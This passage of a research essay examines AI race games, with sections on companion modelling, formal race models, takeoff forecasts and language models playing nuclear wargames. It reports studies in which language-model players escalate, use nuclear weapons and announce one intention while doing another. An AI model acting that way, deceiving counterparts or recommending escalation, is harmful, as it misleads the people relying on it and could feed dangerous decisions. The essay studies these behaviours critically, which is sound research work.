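In the field, companion modellers rarely have a matching village for comparison, so the effect of building a model together is hard to isolate. Bonté, Farolfi and colleagues (2019) used the methods of experimental economics to study this effect in a laboratory, in *Building new kinds of meta-models to analyse experimentally (companion) modelling processes*.

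Twenty students worked in five groups of four. Three groups spent 15 minutes building a shared model of an irrigation scheme with pens and sticky notes, while the other two did a jigsaw puzzle for the same time. The puzzle also made people work together, so any difference was more likely to come from the modelling. All the groups then played 15 rounds of an irrigation game on computers. In each round, players decided how much to pay towards a shared borehole and how much water to use, and those upstream had first access to the water. The students earned between 7 and 60 euros, depending on how well they did.

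Players in both conditions paid about 1.43 tokens a round towards the borehole, although the researchers had expected the modelling groups to cooperate more. The modelling groups earned more on average (0.72 tokens a round compared with 0.60) but shared it less equally. Their upstream players took more water, and the players furthest downstream finished with a loss. Bonté and colleagues suggest that modelling may have made the downstream players more cooperative, so they kept paying for the borehole when they could have withheld money to punish the upstream players.

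If this result held up, it would matter for a jointly built AI race game, because a better shared understanding of the race might mainly help whoever is already ahead. But the result is very fragile. The statistical tests used up to 300 individual decisions, which weren't independent because players in the same group kept reacting to one another. The experiment had only five independent groups, which can be split into three and two in just ten ways. Even if all three modelling groups had earned more than both puzzle groups, chance would produce that result one time in ten. The researchers call the experiment a pilot and say the sample was too small. Its main value is the method, which others could repeat with 50 groups.

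### How the facilitators changed their minds

Most of the published evidence on how AI race games change beliefs comes from personal accounts. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that running Intelligence Rising made the facilitators much more worried about the consequences of a race, especially a direct military conflict over AI. The facilitators also grew "more accepting of the notion of China 'winning' an AI race", particularly if an agreement protects the autonomy of Western states. They now consider agreements that protect both democratic and non-democratic governments critical to a good outcome.

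Most of these are changes in concern or attitude. Someone who becomes more accepting of a Chinese victory doesn't necessarily think it more likely. The facilitators also all say they expect the world to be dramatically different in 10 or 20 years, but they give no earlier estimates to compare this with. They report swinging between optimism and pessimism about whether the outcome will be good for humanity, so it's unclear whether they have become more or less optimistic overall.

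The facilitators may have changed their views on China partly because of their own rules, which hampered the American government with elections and extra checks but placed no equivalent limits on the Chinese government. They could test this by asking colleagues to run a version in which both governments face the same obstacles, then comparing the colleagues' views of China with their own.

Events outside the game also changed the facilitators, who ran it between 2020 and 2024. They admit that they were emotionally unprepared when such rapid AI progress suddenly appeared in a product, and they say they changed the direction of their work in response. People who had never played the game were revising their views in those years too.

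There is less evidence about the players. Gruetzemacher and colleagues believe the game has effectively exposed players to the complexity and uncertainty of AI governance. They also noticed that new players arrived knowing more about AI risk over the four years, but that isn't an effect of the game. Steven Adler, who played the AI Futures Project's exercise, called his account of it *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. His experience shows that a game can change an informed person's mind, but players whose views didn't change have less reason to write an essay about it.

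Gruetzemacher and colleagues also announced an evaluation, by Mani and colleagues, of how the game affects players. Such an evaluation needs a comparison group to separate the game's effect from that of the news. It should also report forecasts separately from concern, because a game designed to raise awareness of catastrophic risk could easily make players more worried without making their forecasts more accurate.

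### Imagination or persuasion?

Critics can object that these games are a form of persuasion. The designers of Intelligence Rising want to make radically transformative AI and its risks feel more plausible, and people who have played through a story may think it more likely than it is. Suppose a game includes a theft, a secret deployment, a blockade of Taiwan, a cyberattack and failed peace talks. If each step has a 50% chance once the previous one has happened, the whole sequence has about a 3% chance. But to the players, each step had an obvious cause, and the many other ways the story could have gone are harder to picture.

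The format adds to the problem because most players take part only once and see one ending. They also never experience the uneventful years that a forecaster has to take into account, because organisers design four-hour games to be eventful.

Defenders can reply that players don't start from a neutral position. Someone who has never imagined an AI company hiding a system from its own government may in effect assign that zero probability, and a vivid game could move them closer to the truth. For example, players who came to expect faster progress after Intelligence Rising probably became more accurate, since the game's exaggerated pace held up well. This is a fair point, but a vivid game would have been just as persuasive if AI progress had stalled.

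The text game about climate disasters gives some reason to doubt both sides' assumption that vivid play changes forecasts. It changed players' feelings a great deal but hardly changed their expectation of harm. However, most people already have an opinion about climate change, while many have none about a takeoff. A game about takeoff may therefore influence them more easily, especially if it lasts for hours and respected colleagues take part.

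Being open about the aim helps, but a player can accept in the debriefing that the game's pace was exaggerated and still leave with a stronger sense that a crisis is near. Neither the player nor the facilitator can judge on the day whether that change is an improvement, because it depends on what happens in the world.

### A study that could tell them apart

Researchers could randomly assign people to two versions of an AI race game with the same briefing, roles and length. In the crisis version, theft is easy and agreements are fragile, so most runs end badly. In the settlement version, inspections work and rivals can win together, so most runs end in a treaty. A third group would read and discuss the briefing without playing.

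Before the session, participants would give probabilities for about 30 events that could happen within 18 months. For example, a leading company might confirm that someone had stolen its model weights, or the American and Chinese governments might agree on inspections. Some events should appear in only one of the game's two versions, and some in neither. Participants would answer again straight after the session and six months later, on forms the facilitators never see.

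If the crisis players now expect more thefts and the settlement players expect more treaties, each group's forecasts reflect the scenario it played, and they can't both be right about the same world. If both groups become more accurate than the people who only discussed the briefing, including on events that neither game showed, play has probably improved their imagination. The researchers could also ask how likely a whole chain of events is, and how likely each step is. A chain can't be more likely than its least likely step, so players who rate it higher have let the story distort their judgment.

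Researchers can measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a game raises the probability players give each event in a set from 10% to 30%. Their score improves from 0.81 to 0.49 for each event that happens and worsens from 0.01 to 0.09 for each one that doesn't, so their average score improves only if more than 20% of the events happen. The same shift can therefore correct a failure of imagination or create a false alarm, and players would feel they had learned just as much in either case.

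Such a study would be large but feasible. If forecasts typically vary by 20 points between people, detecting a 5-point difference between two versions takes about 250 players per version. Players in the same run influence one another, which could nearly double that number, but adjusting for each person's earlier forecast could roughly halve it again. With ten players a run, each version would need about 25 runs. The events also need to be fairly unrelated, or a single surprise, such as a war over Taiwan, could decide which group appears to forecast better.

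The scores would cover only the months after the game, so a player who forecasts company announcements well may still be wrong about superintelligence. But if playing the game made people worse at forecasting those months, they would have little reason to trust what they learned from it about the more distant future.

Measuring whether play changes what organisations do requires a different comparison. If more ministries and companies want to play than the organisers can serve, the early dates could be assigned by lot. While the others wait, researchers could compare the two groups using records such as security reviews ordered, technical staff hired and emergency plans tested. Both groups asked to play, so an interest in AI risk wouldn't explain any difference between them.

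## Computer simulation: formal race models and language-model players

Detecting even a large effect in an AI race game can take about 90 groups for each version of the rules, more than all but a few organisers can manage. Computers can play instead. In a formal model, the modeller writes down what each player wants and works out what such a player would do. More recently, researchers have given language models a briefing and let them write out moves as people would. Both approaches make it easier to run many games, but they replace the people whose behaviour the game was supposed to reveal.

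### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. (This Armstrong is not the one who tested role-play as a forecasting method.) Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

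A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, much as in Intelligence Rising, where a team gains nothing when a rival deploys safely. When µ is large, the most talented team usually wins, but when µ is small, a reckless team can easily overtake a more talented one.

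Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know. In the table, k stands for en − e + 1, and Δ is the gap in capability between the best team and the second best.

| What each team knows | Safety the winner chooses (at most 1) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
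| Nothing, not even its own capability | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en) |
| Its own capability, x | x/k | kⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/e | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ) |

The first formula for the risk of disaster applies when µ is at most en; above that, the risk is zero. The second applies when µ is at least k; below that, the risk is 1 − nµ/((n + 1)k). The last applies when µ is at least e; for smaller µ, its final term drops out.

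Suppose two teams have µ = 2 and e = 1, and their capabilities turn out to be 1.2 and 0.8. If neither team knows anything about these capabilities, both choose complete safety. Cutting safety by 0.01 would raise a team's chance of winning by 0.005, and winning is worth at most 1, so the expected gain is at most 0.005. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds 0.01 to the risk of disaster. That is an expected loss of 0.005, which at least offsets the gain.

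If each team knows only its own capability, the stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.6 and the weaker team chooses 0.4. The stronger team wins, with a 40% risk of disaster. If both know everything, the stronger team knows that its rival could drop all precautions and score 0.8. To stay ahead, it lowers its own safety level to 0.4, which raises the risk to 60%.

Information lowers the risk in some races. With capabilities of 1.8 and 0.4, a leader who can see the gap takes every precaution, while a leader who knows only its own capability accepts a 10% risk of disaster. But the gap is below 1 in three quarters of all races, and in those an informed leader has to cut corners. Averaged over every possible pair of capabilities, the chance of disaster is zero when teams know neither capability, 1/3 when each knows only its own and 5/12 when each knows both.

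| Teams, µ and e | No information | Own capability | Everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, µ = 2, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Halving the enmity nearly halves the risk in the two cases with information. Knowing about rivals can also be safer than knowing only about oneself (third row), so the popular summary that "information is dangerous" is too simple.

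The result is also not evidence against inspections. The model deals with information about rivals' capabilities, not their caution, and no team can prove that it is being careful or sign a treaty. A leader who could do either might not need to cut corners. Most of the danger comes from the score c − s, in which each unit of safety reduces speed by a full unit. If safety research also made AI more useful, as it sometimes does, the penalty would be smaller.

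Organisers could test the prediction about information with human players. Teams in Intelligence Rising may already keep their research secret, so half the groups could play with every team's progress visible and half with all of it hidden. If teams deployed equally early in both conditions, the equilibrium would be a poor predictor of these players' behaviour.

### Who bears the disaster

Armstrong and colleagues assume that teams reach the equilibrium by calculation. In an evolutionary model, players instead tend to copy whoever is doing better. Han and colleagues use such a model in *To regulate or not* (2019), where companies must complete a certain number of development steps to win. Safe companies pay an extra cost and move at normal speed, while unsafe companies avoid that cost and move faster but may suffer a setback.

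As an example that ignores the extra cost, suppose the prize is worth 100, the race takes ten steps, and unsafe companies move 1.5 times as fast. Two safe companies finish after ten rounds and split the prize, so each earns 5 a round. An unsafe company with a safe rival finishes in under seven rounds and takes the whole prize, earning 15 a round before allowing for setbacks. Two unsafe companies earn 7.5 a round each, again before setbacks.

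| Chance of a setback | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 6 | 12 |
| 50% | 5 | 3.75 | 7.5 |
| 90% | 5 | 0.75 | 1.5 |

At 20%, the companies are better off if both are unsafe. At 50%, they would be better off if both were safe, but either could earn more by cheating, and others would then copy it. At 90%, cheating no longer earns a company more once most companies are safe. A rule that forces everyone to be safe therefore solves a problem for the companies only at 50%, where they would prefer that outcome but could not sustain it themselves. The number of steps also matters, because a longer race spreads the prize over more steps, so a company's everyday costs and earnings count for more.

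All of this assumes that a setback harms only the unsafe company, and the 20% case looks harmless only for that reason. Fernández Domingos and Han kept the same assumption in their laboratory race, which participants played for money. They also added an evolutionary model with four types of player: always safe, always unsafe, and two that respond to the opponent. The model reproduces the differences they found between levels of risk, but, as with the irrigation games, other sets of rules might have reproduced them equally well.

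*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper (Root, 2026), models the race as a game between the United States and China. It starts with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation. Cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but the two states end up sabotaging each other. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated play or pre-emptive strikes makes the outcome worse. The result for repeated play is surprising, because repetition often helps cooperation by letting each side punish the other for cheating. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds a growing risk of catastrophe.

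Some invented payoffs show why. Suppose mutual cooperation is worth 3 to each state and mutual sabotage 2. A state that sabotages a cooperative rival gets 4 and leaves the rival with 1. Sabotage is then the better choice whatever the rival does. Now suppose that each state that chooses sabotage also adds a probability p of a catastrophe that lowers both states' payoffs by 10. Sabotaging a cooperative rival is then worth 4 − 10p, which is less than 3 once p exceeds 10%. The same threshold applies against a rival that sabotages, so above 10% cooperation is always the better choice, even if neither state has become more trusting or generous.

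*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, because racing raises the risk of disaster and makes the other side more likely to race. It also warns against reading much into the numbers in such payoff tables beyond their order. The disagreement is about one cell, which shows whether a state that races alone ends up better off than one that cooperates. Mathematics can't determine that value, and neither can a few more runs of a game whose designer has already set it through a win condition.

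### How fast AI speeds up its own development

Race models usually take the speed of AI progress as given, while takeoff models estimate it. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates a leading company whose AI does a growing share of its own research.

The simulation repeats a loop in which AI takes over some of the coding, so the company can set up experiments faster. "Research taste", meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them, determines how useful each experiment is. The experiments lead to better training methods, which combine with additional chips to produce more capable AI. That AI codes faster and has better taste, so the next round takes less time.

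Two things slow the loop down. Experiments need computing power, which faster coding doesn't supply, and each improvement takes more research effort than the last. If AI's taste improves quickly enough to make up for this, each doubling of ability takes less time than the one before. The loop can therefore produce an explosion or a slowdown, depending on the ratio of each doubling time to the previous one. Suppose the first doubling takes ten months. If each later one takes 80% as long as the one before, all the doublings that will ever happen fit into 50 months. If each takes 20% longer, the fifth alone takes 21 months.

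The AI Futures Project acknowledges that only some of the model's parameters rest on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. One of them caused particular trouble. The original version relied on time horizons, the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a single parameter for whether growth in these horizons speeds up could move the date of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. (METR is an organisation that evaluates AI systems.)

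In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded the weakness in August and added a different starting point, coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers at AI companies work because of AI. They extrapolate how far this multiplier exceeds 1. If AI makes engineers twice as fast today and the excess doubles every six months, AI will make them three times as fast in six months and five times as fast in a year.

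A game could borrow something even simpler, the pace multiplier. This is how many months of progress at the old pace a company now makes in one month because of AI. If a level of the technology tree takes 12 months at the old pace, a multiplier of 2 cuts that to 6. Players can question the multiplier and researchers can measure it, unlike a facilitator's sense of how fast things should move.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct measurement so far. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026)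 reports an estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate on a combined index of benchmarks, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Applying that share to the extra 0.9 gives a pace multiplier of about 1.7. METR also said it wouldn't be surprised if the overall pace were nearer 1.3 or 3 times the old one, which would make the multiplier about 1.2 or 2.6 with the same 80% share. The 12-month level would take about ten months with the lowest multiplier, seven with the middle one and less than five with the highest. An organiser could run the game with each of the three multipliers.

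Outsiders can't fully check these figures because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work. Even so, a 2026 game with no speed-up would now be harder to defend than one with a multiplier of 1.7.

The multiplier applies to all progress, so it isn't the same as engineers' productivity. Suppose a third of progress comes from adding chips, which AI doesn't accelerate, and research speed rises only with the square root of labour because experiments wait for computing power. Overall progress then runs 1.7 times as fast only if research runs about twice as fast, which takes the equivalent of more than four times the staff. A designer who turns "engineers are 1.7 times as productive" into a multiplier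 of 1.7 will make takeoff much too fast.

METR's figure was also hard to reconcile with the AI Futures Model. Less than three months earlier, even the model's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November 2026. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, treat this as a failure of the model and look for the cause. Takeoff models are rarely tested against dated predictions, and the team deserves credit for publishing numbers that could be wrong.

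The team then kept only the simulated histories that matched METR's figure of 1.7. In these, the median date for an AI that makes human researchers obsolete at an AI company was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. All the forecasters on the team now expect such an AI in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Because the team filtered the histories to match METR's figure, the match isn't evidence that the model is accurate.

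How the multiplier on research speed grows matters more to a game than its value today. Suppose a team must climb three levels that each take 12 months at the old pace. With a constant multiplier of 1.7, the climb takes 21 months. If the multiplier rises to 3 for the second level and 6 for the third, it takes 13 months, and the last level takes only two, too little time for a government to hold a hearing. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation of METR's findings leads to superintelligence within a year.

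Whether it compounds may depend on the kind of research taste involved. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) adapted the AI Futures Model to separate skill at predicting which small experiments will still work at full scale from skill at judging whether a better score reflects anything of real value. The second skill is harder to measure and therefore harder to train. In the adapted model, AI first outperforms top experts at virtually everything in June 2027 if both skills improve equally fast, and in February 2029 if the second improves a sixth as fast. In a game, that difference determines whether the crisis stays within one American presidency or reaches the next, but nobody has measured the relative rate of improvement well.

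### Language models take the seats

Language-model players can propose a new treaty, which the equations in a formal race model cannot, and organisers don't have to pay for their travel or meals. Turn Zero's *Adapt the Doctrine, Not Just the Kit* (2026), by a wargaming practitioner, argues that their main attraction is scale. Games with people usually get one or two runs, whereas organisers can now have language models play a scenario thousands of times, with different starting conditions, before the human players begin.

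Emery describes how the American military, before language models existed, tried using computer models as players, which made play more "rational" but also led to more nuclear use. The first tests with language models raised a similar concern. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which Rivera and colleagues had five language models, including GPT-4, act as national leaders, with options ranging from trade agreements to nuclear attack. All five escalated at the start by a statistically significant amount, sometimes suddenly, although peaceful actions were more common overall.

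That study had no human players for comparison. In the same year, Lamparth and colleagues had 214 national security experts play out a crisis between the United States and China, and had language models simulate teams facing the same choices, such as whether a new AI weapon should fire automatically. The models' choices were similar to the experts' overall but differed on particular actions. The simulated discussions were unrealistically harmonious, and describing the simulated players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change their choices.

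Those language models are long out of date, so the results are now of historical interest, but few newer tests have copied the most useful part of the design, putting people and machines in the same game. Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) set language models against each other in nuclear crises between two fictional powers. Payne explains in *Shall we play a game?* (2026) that each player could announce one intention and then do something else, and could remember being deceived. The models produced about 760,000 words of reasoning and differed systematically from one another. They used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the simulations.

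League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, expected to see the same. Their game put two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, in a border crisis. In the first version, the players set their own aims and avoided war, although they carried out nuclear demonstrations. In the second, Red received new tactical nuclear weapons, and both sides still avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third, the designers gave Red the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms, and both sides used nuclear weapons.

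League and Dawson suggest that the objective matters more than the language model's disposition. Others blame training text that contains a lot of deterrence theory and little about de-escalation. The study had too few runs of each version to show which explanation is right, as its authors admit. If each version had three runs, and nuclear weapons appeared in every run of the last version and none of the second, chance alone would split the runs that way one time in 20. The game also differed from Payne's in two ways at once, since its players had no set goals at first and wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu.

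Games between language models are easy to repeat, so researchers could test whether an explicit win condition or a menu of moves leads the models to use nuclear weapons. They could play four versions, with and without the win condition and with free moves or a menu, a hundred times each. If nuclear use is more common with the win condition in both formats, that condition is the likely cause. The result would also matter for games with people, because scoring is a leading explanation for why no team in Intelligence Rising delayed its final deployment.

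Some researchers simplify further and remove the opposing player. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), a language model advises a state that has already armed its nuclear weapons. The researchers scripted the first nine rounds, so the model makes only the tenth and last decision, on a scale from 0 (do nothing) to 10 (launch). The rival has no nuclear weapons and can't retaliate. Only the language of the prompt varies, and the rest of the paper's title recommends asking in Japanese. This is a good check for organisers to copy, because a real adviser's recommendation shouldn't change when the briefing is translated.

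*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions with blanks for the countries. In one, an enemy's conventional strikes have destroyed half of a state's nuclear arsenal. Google's Gemini, advising the United States against China, chose a threat over a nuclear first strike. Researchers can swap the countries to see whether the advice changes when China is under attack. The benchmark also counts refusals as results. Suppose a language model refuses to answer in 30 of 100 runs and launches in 14 of the other 70. The launch rate is 14% if refusals count and 20% if they don't, so omitting the refusals without disclosure makes the model look more aggressive.

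### People and personas in one game

The CIA and In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that serves American intelligence agencies, have tried mixing people with language models in a system called Snow Globe, which grew out of Hogan and Brennen's work on open-ended wargames. It can play allies or enemies, invent new events and adjudicate. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in April 2025 in which six people, each with an AI assistant, worked out a response to a geopolitical crisis. They could choose among six personas, including a pacifist, an aggressor and a strategist.

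In a survey after the game, players rated the experience 4.25 out of 5, and three quarters said their assistant had suggested a course of action they hadn't considered. Three quarters of six is not a whole number, so some players can't have answered. Four responses would fit every figure in the article, in which case three people reported a new idea. Three is enough for a game meant to find new options, provided someone checks that the ideas were good. All the respondents thought their assistant "seemed accurate", but only one player, the most experienced with AI, ever asked for its sources.

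An earlier trial is more informative about language models as stand-ins. The team built a persona for each participant from a survey and was surprised by how similarly the personas behaved. Mistral 7B, the small language model used in the trial, often leaned towards negotiation even when its persona called for something else. GPT-3.5, a larger model, did so less. Better prompts and newer models probably help, but six role descriptions still may not produce six different players. An organiser can check by removing the names from the moves and seeing whether a reader can tell the aggressor from the pacifist.

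Cohen (2026) argues in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* that the problem has more fundamental causes than prompts. Human players hold grudges, forget things, and understand that the point of the exercise is the survival of those they represent. A language model draws on far more information than any official and may not keep a secret. Organisers can write a grudge into a model's persona or limit the information it is given, but they must then decide how much the grudge should matter, which they could have learned by watching a human player.

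The objection is strong when a game is supposed to show how officials behave, but much weaker when organisers want to find faults in the rules. If a language model discovers that a team can win Intelligence Rising by stealing everything on the last turn, the loophole exists whether or not a minister would have used it.

### A player that also decides what happens

Rivera and colleagues also had a language model adjudicate, and Snow Globe can do the same. Matlin (2026), in *AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, objects that the model's output then determines both what an actor attempts and what becomes true in the simulation. The resulting failures include "role collapse" and "escalation-through-adjudication". Matlin argues that nobody should use such games to inform policy without an auditable safety case, and that their proper use for now is to stress-test AI systems that might influence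 decisions.

Suppose a language model playing China orders a cyberattack on an American laboratory and describes it as precise and deniable. The same model, acting as adjudicator, accepts this description and rules that the attack succeeds. It then retaliates as the United States. Cyberattacks might lead to war in most of a thousand such runs, even though the simulation never tested whether the attacks were feasible. A human facilitator can make the same mistake, but the players can argue back, and they don't share all of the facilitator's assumptions.

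Organisers can measure how much the adjudicator affects the results by changing the adjudicator and keeping the same players. In one set of runs, the language model that plays also rules on the moves. In a second, a different company's language model makes the rulings, and in a third, organisers set fixed odds and roll dice. If war breaks out in 70% of runs in the first set and 30% in the third, much of the escalation comes from the rulings.

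The adjudicator's consistency also needs checking, because small inconsistencies add up. If a judge would reverse one ruling in ten when asked again, and a game with four teams and six turns needs 24 rulings, every ruling would stay the same in only about 8% of runs. *Thumb on the scale* (2026), which draws on traditional wargaming practices to improve AI judging, cites work by Verga and colleagues on replacing a single AI judge with a panel of different language models. A panel can average out random inconsistencies, but it can't correct a mistaken belief that all its members share, such as that secret projects usually succeed.

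### A thousand runs of one language model

Suppose a language model plays an AI company and deploys an unsafe system in 600 of 1,000 runs. The margin of error is only about 3 percentage points, much smaller than it would be for 43 runs with people, but it applies only to how often this model deploys with this briefing. Repeating the run shows how consistent the model is and doesn't show how other players would act.

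The correction for runs that share a facilitator also applies to runs that share a language model. With the same illustrative similarity of 0.2, a thousand runs of one model provide about as much evidence about decision-makers in general as five independent runs. Ten models with a hundred runs each would provide as much as about 48. Even that estimate is optimistic, because companies train their language models on much of the same text and by similar methods. Pham and colleagues had language models play the laboratory race and titled their paper *Humans Are More Diverse*.

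AI race games have an additional problem, because that shared text probably includes AI 2027 and many arguments about it. If language models playing OpenBrain's rivals steal its weights and race to superintelligence, they may be continuing a story from that text. Invented company names and an unfamiliar opening would make this less likely, and organisers could check for it by asking the language model to predict the scenario's ending before play begins.

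Large numbers of runs are still useful for comparing rules. If ten language models all deploy less often when two teams can win together, the effect probably isn't a quirk of one model. To find out whether the rule also affects people, organisers could test 50 rule changes on language models, then try the five with the largest effects and five with almost none on human groups, without telling the facilitators which are which. If the first five also change human play more than the other five, language models are a useful filter for that game; otherwise, their results apply only to language models.

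## A worked example: a co-built AI race game

Nobody appears to have published an AI race game that stakeholders built, played and corrected as an agent-based model, though a few projects come close. *AGI Multi-Agent Alignment Simulation* (DavidGhiberdic and Zoe L, 2026) simulates a race between Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek, but each company's own language model makes its decisions. A workshop at Teesside University in March 2026 brought researchers together to design models of AI governance and run them with language models, but it did not include the companies and officials being modelled.

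The closest match is AI FORA, a project about welfare services. *Participatory Modelling and Simulation to Improve AI-based Public Social Services* (Ahrweiler and Gilbert, 2026) describes the project's attempts to combine games and agent-based models so that stakeholders could help decide how AI should assess applicants. The team completed the full method only in Catalonia, where social workers score people's needs with the Self-Sufficiency Matrix. The researchers drew a flowchart of the existing process, turned it into an agent-based model and then into a game, and asked social workers to divide a limited budget among applicants.

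Playing the game revealed that social workers routinely used criteria missing from the official tool and made different decisions about identical applicants. They then revised the rules. In a published example of 12 applicants, eight were worse off after a round under the old rules, while all 12 were better off under the new ones. This comparison is weak because the two groups started with different scores and the model automatically improves the score of anyone who gets support. The finding about missing criteria is more reliable, and an AI race game could be used to look for similar gaps.

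### Two developers with ten units each

A co-built race game could start with a model that fits on a card. This one is invented, and none of its numbers is an estimate. Two developers each divide 10 units of effort a round between capability and safety. The first to reach 30 units of capability deploys its system, which ends the game. If both reach 30 in the same round, a coin toss decides which deploys. The chance that the system is safe is the developer's safety units divided by 20, up to 100%. A developer scores 10 points for deploying a safe system and nothing otherwise.

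A careful developer spends 6 units on capability and 4 on safety each round. Its capability reaches 30 in round 5, so it deploys then. By that point it has 20 units of safety, and its system is certain to be safe. A developer that rushes with an 8/2 split has 32 units of capability by round 4, but only 8 units of safety, so its system has an 8/20, or 40%, chance of being safe.

If both developers are careful, each wins the coin toss half the time and scores 5 points on average. Rushing against a careful rival earns an average of 4 points, because the rusher always deploys first but succeeds only 40% of the time. Against a rival that rushes, a careful developer never gets to deploy and scores nothing, while one that also rushes scores 2 on average. Rushing is therefore the better choice for a developer that thinks its rival is more than one-third likely to rush.

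Now suppose a treaty forbids deployment before round 5, so a rusher gains nothing by reaching 30 early. By round 5 it has 10 units of safety and a 50% chance of success, but it deploys only if it wins the coin toss.

| Split (capability/safety) | No treaty, careful rival | No treaty, rushing rival | Treaty, either rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6/4 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 8/2 | 4 | 2 | 2.5 |

Under the treaty, a developer earns twice as much by being careful as by rushing, whatever its rival does, so careful developers no longer have to trust each other.

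### Challenging the rules

In this hypothetical example, two AI companies, a regulator and a foreign ministry send people to correct the model, following the usual companion modelling procedure. Their remarks are invented too, and each change applies separately to the original model.

An engineer objects that safety tests on a weak early system reveal little about the final one. The group agrees that safety work should count only half in any round that a developer starts with fewer than 15 units of capability. The 6/4 split now gives a 70% chance of safety instead of 100%. A developer does better by spending 10, 10 and 9 units on capability in the first three rounds, stopping just short of deployment, and then putting nearly everything into safety. The developer then deploys in round 5 with 20 units of safety, all counted in full.

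For three rounds, though, the safest plan looks like a reckless one. A rival that can see only capability may panic and drop its own precautions, so inspectors would need to check safety work as well. An engineer might raise the same objection in the debrief of an ordinary tabletop exercise, but it would probably remain a comment in the notes, and nobody would work out that it changes what inspectors need to see.

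### Playing and explaining

Players also find moves that the modeller overlooked. Under the original rules, a player could choose 8/2 for three rounds and 6/4 in the fourth. That makes 30 units of capability and 10 of safety, so the chance of a safe system is 50% instead of 40%. Rushing now earns 5 points against a careful rival, the same as caution, and earns more than caution if there is any chance the rival will rush. The modeller's conclusion that caution is the better choice between developers who mostly trust each other depended on an unstated assumption that players keep the same split every round.

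Before each round, players should write down what they expect their rival to do, and afterwards explain their own choice. One player may rush because she expects her rival to, while another may rush because he thinks a 40% chance of safety is good enough. An inspection that proves the rival is careful might slow the first player but not the second. Many tabletop exercises include a debriefing, but players who haven't recorded their expectations in advance can easily adjust their reasons to fit the result.

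Some players may rush because they get the arithmetic wrong. Pham and colleagues tested for this in language models playing a similar race, using 41 short questions on matters such as the rules, the current position and the payoffs. The models could recall the rules well and still lose track of the game or miscalculate what a choice was worth, and giving them correct arithmetic could change their later moves. Organisers should test people too, for example by asking each player what an 8/2 split leads to. If players who know the answer rush less, some of the rushing comes from confusion.

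Software could also let the group replay a decision. Kupusovic and colleagues explain that Cormas, a modelling platform, lets users return to an earlier stage of a simulation and try something else. A group could go back to round 3 and see whether the same players slow down if their rival lets them inspect its work. The players would already know how the first attempt ended, so the replay can suggest an explanation but can't confirm it.

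### Fitting rules to half the runs

After 40 runs, the researchers could use 20 to work out how players decide and keep the other 20 for testing. Suppose a rule with five adjustable thresholds predicts 80% of choices in the first 20 runs but 58% in the other 20. A simpler rule, that players copy their rival's last split, predicts 70% and 68%. The researchers should keep the copying rule, because the complicated one fits chance patterns in the first 20 runs. In an ordinary exercise, researchers use every run to form the explanation, so they have none left to test it.

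The halves should contain different people, and the researchers should count whole runs, not individual choices, as Pham and colleagues do.

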